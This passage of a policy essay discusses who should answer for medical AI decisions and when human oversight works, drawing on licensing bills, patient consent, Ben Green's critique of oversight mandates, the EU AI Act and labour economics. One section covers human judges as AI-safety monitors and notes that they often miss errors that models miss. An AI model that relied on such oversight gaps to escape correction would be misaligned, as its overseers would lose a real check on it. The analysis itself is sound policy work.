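Responsibility could also fall on a company. A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would let states license firms whose AI diagnoses and prescribes without human supervision of each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the bill recognises a provider-patient relationship between such a service and a patient who relies on it. A firm would first get a two-year provisional licence. If the state hadn't decided within 90 days, it would have to issue this licence automatically on the firm's sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa. The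 bill shows that the law could make a company answerable for an AI's decisions without involving a doctor in each one, though a licence issued by default would be a weak assurance that the firm deserves it.

The AMA's own position leaves some room for this. Whyte says in Axios that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. But according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the association's October 2026 framework requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence, which implies that AI could gain some authority with enough evidence.

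A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know how it was made. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that doctors should have to tell patients when AI played a meaningful part in a diagnosis. Courts already treat a change of surgeon, or a trainee taking over, as relevant to consent. The proposed rule wouldn't let patients veto the use of AI or give them a right to care from humans only. A right to contest requires someone with the authority, time and competence to change the decision afterwards, but it doesn't require a person to take part in the original decision. That role is closer to the outside corrector that Baum and Laux describe than to a doctor who approves every case.

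Some medical choices have no correct answer for an AI to find. Suppose surgery on a small aneurysm carries an immediate 5% risk of a disabling stroke, while leaving it alone carries a 1% risk of bleeding every year. Even if an AI estimated both risks better than any surgeon, a patient who hopes to attend a wedding next month and one who can't bear the worry could reasonably choose differently. Parsons and Rodman make the same point about trials and guidelines, which reflect the people and goals that researchers studied.

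This is a strong argument for involving the patient but a weaker one for involving the doctor, because doctors can misjudge what patients want and software can ask patients directly. It also points to a limit of complementary training, since a team-aware loss scores decisions against a true answer. Where there is none, developers can only train a model to imitate someone's choices, and comparing accuracy can't establish who should decide.

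### People as a check with different errors

In AI safety, the case for keeping human judges depends on people making different mistakes from the models they check. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the nonprofit Sampura Research on this idea in 2026. They plan to start by building better "judges", meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI behaved correctly and as intended. They say most research on supervising advanced AI uses language models in place of human judges, because models are cheaper and faster and because many researchers expect people to matter less. They expect people to have complementary strengths for many years, and argue that trusted human judges add a layer of defence whose errors are uncorrelated with the AI's.

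In the tests by Shi and colleagues, people's errors overlapped with each model's, so "uncorrelated" is too strong, but they overlapped less than the two models' errors did with each other. That is still an advantage, and it could matter most if models trained in similar ways share a flaw that none of them can detect. But it helps only if people catch errors that the models miss, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught very little that the classifier had missed.

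People who replied to Sampura's plan were broadly sympathetic but raised several problems. The founders want judges to assess matters such as cultural bias and dependence on companion chatbots. Reasonable people disagree about these, so it isn't clear whose labels should count as correct. The founders also intend to improve judges step by step against a leaderboard, which could raise scores without improving judgment. And if the methods work equally well for making AI more capable, they may not help safety in particular. The lack of agreed labels is the most basic problem, because without them nobody can measure whether a human judge corrected the AI or merely disagreed with it.

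### When the law requires human oversight

Requiring human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work. Ben Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require. The policies then give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when the algorithm fails.

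Green and Emanuel both start from people's poor record at correcting algorithms, but they draw opposite conclusions. Emanuel would remove the person where the AI is better. Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Under Green's proposal, the agency shouldn't use an algorithm that is safe only with effective oversight if nobody can provide that oversight. They disagree partly because they have different examples in mind. Emanuel's is software that outperforms doctors on tasks with checkable answers, while Green's are systems such as those that predict reoffending, where both the accuracy and the fairness of the decision are in dispute.

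Part of Green's objection applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but this is weak protection, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output appear to have misled even doctors trained to use AI. It also requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that people should catch. A provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about bias, and still have overseers who approve nearly everything.

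The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A delay would give regulators time to ask for tests with planted errors, which would provide some of the evidence Green wants.

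### The effect on workers

Economists have a separate reason to favour AI that complements people. In their sense of the word, technology complements workers if it makes their labour more valuable, whether or not a worker and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them, and that wealth and influence pass to the machines' owners. He argues that workers remain necessary and can claim a share of the gains if machines extend their abilities instead. He also thinks companies automate too much, partly because the American tax system favours capital over labour.

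In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that technology helps workers most when it creates new tasks for them and makes their expertise more useful, and that market forces won't necessarily produce such technology. They recommend more equal taxes on labour and capital, and public funding for research on AI that complements workers.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can extend what another person can do. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which made it less valuable to them but let many other people drive for a living. In medicine, software that diagnosed as well as a specialist might let nurses treat patients who now wait months for an appointment. The specialists could lose income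 while nurses and patients gained.

The reply weakens any general rule against automation, but it doesn't guarantee that the gains will be widely shared. More people may become able to do a job while their pay falls. Training for the team's accuracy doesn't secure what Brynjolfsson wants either. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support greatly reduced radiologists' reading workload. A hospital could use the time saved to see more patients or to employ fewer radiologists, and the training objective doesn't affect that choice.

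### Dividing the work

A hospital can give some tasks to AI alone and others to people alone, rather than replacing doctors entirely or involving them in every decision. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose this for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). In one arrangement, AI gathers the patient's history before a radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and AI then drafts the report. In a third, AI reads the clear cases and radiologists read the rest.

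Doctors have done worst when weighing an AI's answer against their own on every case, and this avoids that. It also fits the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that a hospital should usually send an X-ray either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist. How much work to give the AI then becomes a practical matter that can change with the evidence. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports an estimate by McKinsey consultants that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States, which, if correct, still leaves about four-fifths to people for now.

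Dividing cases between AI and people amounts to deferral, so it needs the same audits and updates. Accuracy alone also can't determine which tasks each should do. Even if an AI estimated an aneurysm's risk of bleeding better than every doctor, the hospital would still need the patient to decide whether to operate and someone to be accountable for the result.
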